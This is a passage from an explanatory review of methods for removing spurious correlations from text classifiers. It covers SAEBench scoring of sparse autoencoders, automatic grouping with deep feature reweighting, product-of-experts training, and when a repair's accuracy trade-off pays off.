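Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned the procedure into an automatic test in *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures that they applied to more than 200 autoencoders. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the score as

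S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

where the best possible accuracy comes from a classifier trained without the spurious pattern. On this scale, the figures from Marks and colleagues for removal without retraining give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

A design called Matryoshka separated concepts best, though it did slightly worse on the usual measures of autoencoder quality. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that improved the score for spurious patterns on another small Pythia model.

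In these automatic tests, a program trained to recognise gender chooses which features to remove. The tests therefore measure how cleanly an autoencoder separates a pattern that someone has already named and labelled. They do not test the most interesting claim about SHIFT, that a person looking through the features would notice the pattern.

### Repair without human judgements

Programs can also carry out the whole repair. After UNMASK finds and confirms the patterns a classifier relies on, Ravuru and Srivastava use them to divide the training texts into groups. In an invented set of 1,000 comments, 58 toxic and 42 harmless comments have a pattern, while 90 toxic and 810 harmless ones don't. The program keeps 42 comments from each of these four groups. Half of the comments with the pattern are now toxic, as are half of those without it, so the pattern no longer predicts the label.

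Deep feature reweighting then retrains only the classifier's last layer on the balanced groups. People usually have to label these groups, for instance by marking which comments mention religion. With automatic groups, the method raised BERT's accuracy in the worst category of the CivilComments collection from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand, so the automatic groups were at least as good.

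The same method failed on natural language inference. For BERT, it cost 3.4 points on ordinary MultiNLI examples and gained nothing in robustness. A "product of experts" worked better there. During training, this method multiplies the main classifier's probabilities by those of a small model that sees only the spurious patterns:

P(y | x) ∝ P_main(y | x) · P_patterns(y | x)

The main classifier gains little by also learning the patterns on examples where they already give the right label. The small model is then discarded. A version that also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points. On CivilComments, this version did worse than retraining the last layer, so a developer can't know in advance which repair to use.

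Other automatic repairs don't require naming the pattern. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tested rescaling a model's internal features before training a simple classifier on them. The rescaling helped the worst-performing groups in two image collections but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

Sakib and colleagues correct predictions one at a time, without retraining the model. Their program compares how strongly a language model favours "yes" or "no" at an intermediate layer and at the last one. If the preference has grown, the program reinforces it. If a preference for "yes" has not grown, the program pushes against it. If the two layers disagree, it leaves the answer alone. On the hospital summaries, this corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, the method raises accuracy if the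 model was right less than about 93% of the time before correction.

It reduced the effect of changing the patient's gender but did not remove it. The share of answers that changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes.

### What a repair costs and what people add

Most of these repairs lower accuracy on texts like the training data. If a repair loses L points on familiar texts and gains G points on texts from elsewhere, it raises overall accuracy when the share of texts from elsewhere is greater than

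L / (L + G)

When Ribeiro and colleagues cleaned the newsgroup classifier by hand, its accuracy fell 5.4 points on held-out messages and rose 11.7 on the web pages. Cleaning is therefore worthwhile if more than about 32% of the texts resemble the web pages. The product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy by at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI and raised it by 12.6 on HANS, so about 9% of texts resembling HANS would be enough. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%, but the repair there is meant to make the classifier fairer to the groups in the worst category, so average accuracy isn't enough to judge whether it is worthwhile.

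A repair can make a classifier more accurate on some texts and less accurate on others. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two product-of-experts repairs on CivilComments, one based on UNMASK's patterns and one on a list of single words. For each of the eight identity groups, the UNMASK repair was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Choosing between the repairs means deciding whether it is worse to flag a harmless comment about a group or to miss an attack on it.

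People can also recognise when a program is correcting a pattern that isn't spurious. For example, insults are a legitimate sign of toxicity, but UNMASK's balanced groups teach the classifier to rely less on them. A moderator could read the descriptions of the ten patterns in a few minutes and strike out the one about insults. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test this, but it would take far less effort than inspecting 768 word clouds, and it would require the kind of judgement that crowd workers made well in the newsgroup experiments.

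All the successful repairs based on human judgement involved tasks that people can do themselves, such as telling hockey from baseball or a surgeon from a nurse. With hotel reviews, most people shown a word cloud of "floor" or "Chicago" would probably say it could indicate either class. FIND's rule would then switch off both features, whether or not they are useful. For a task like this, it would be safer to keep a feature that people are unsure about until someone has tested it on reviews from another city.
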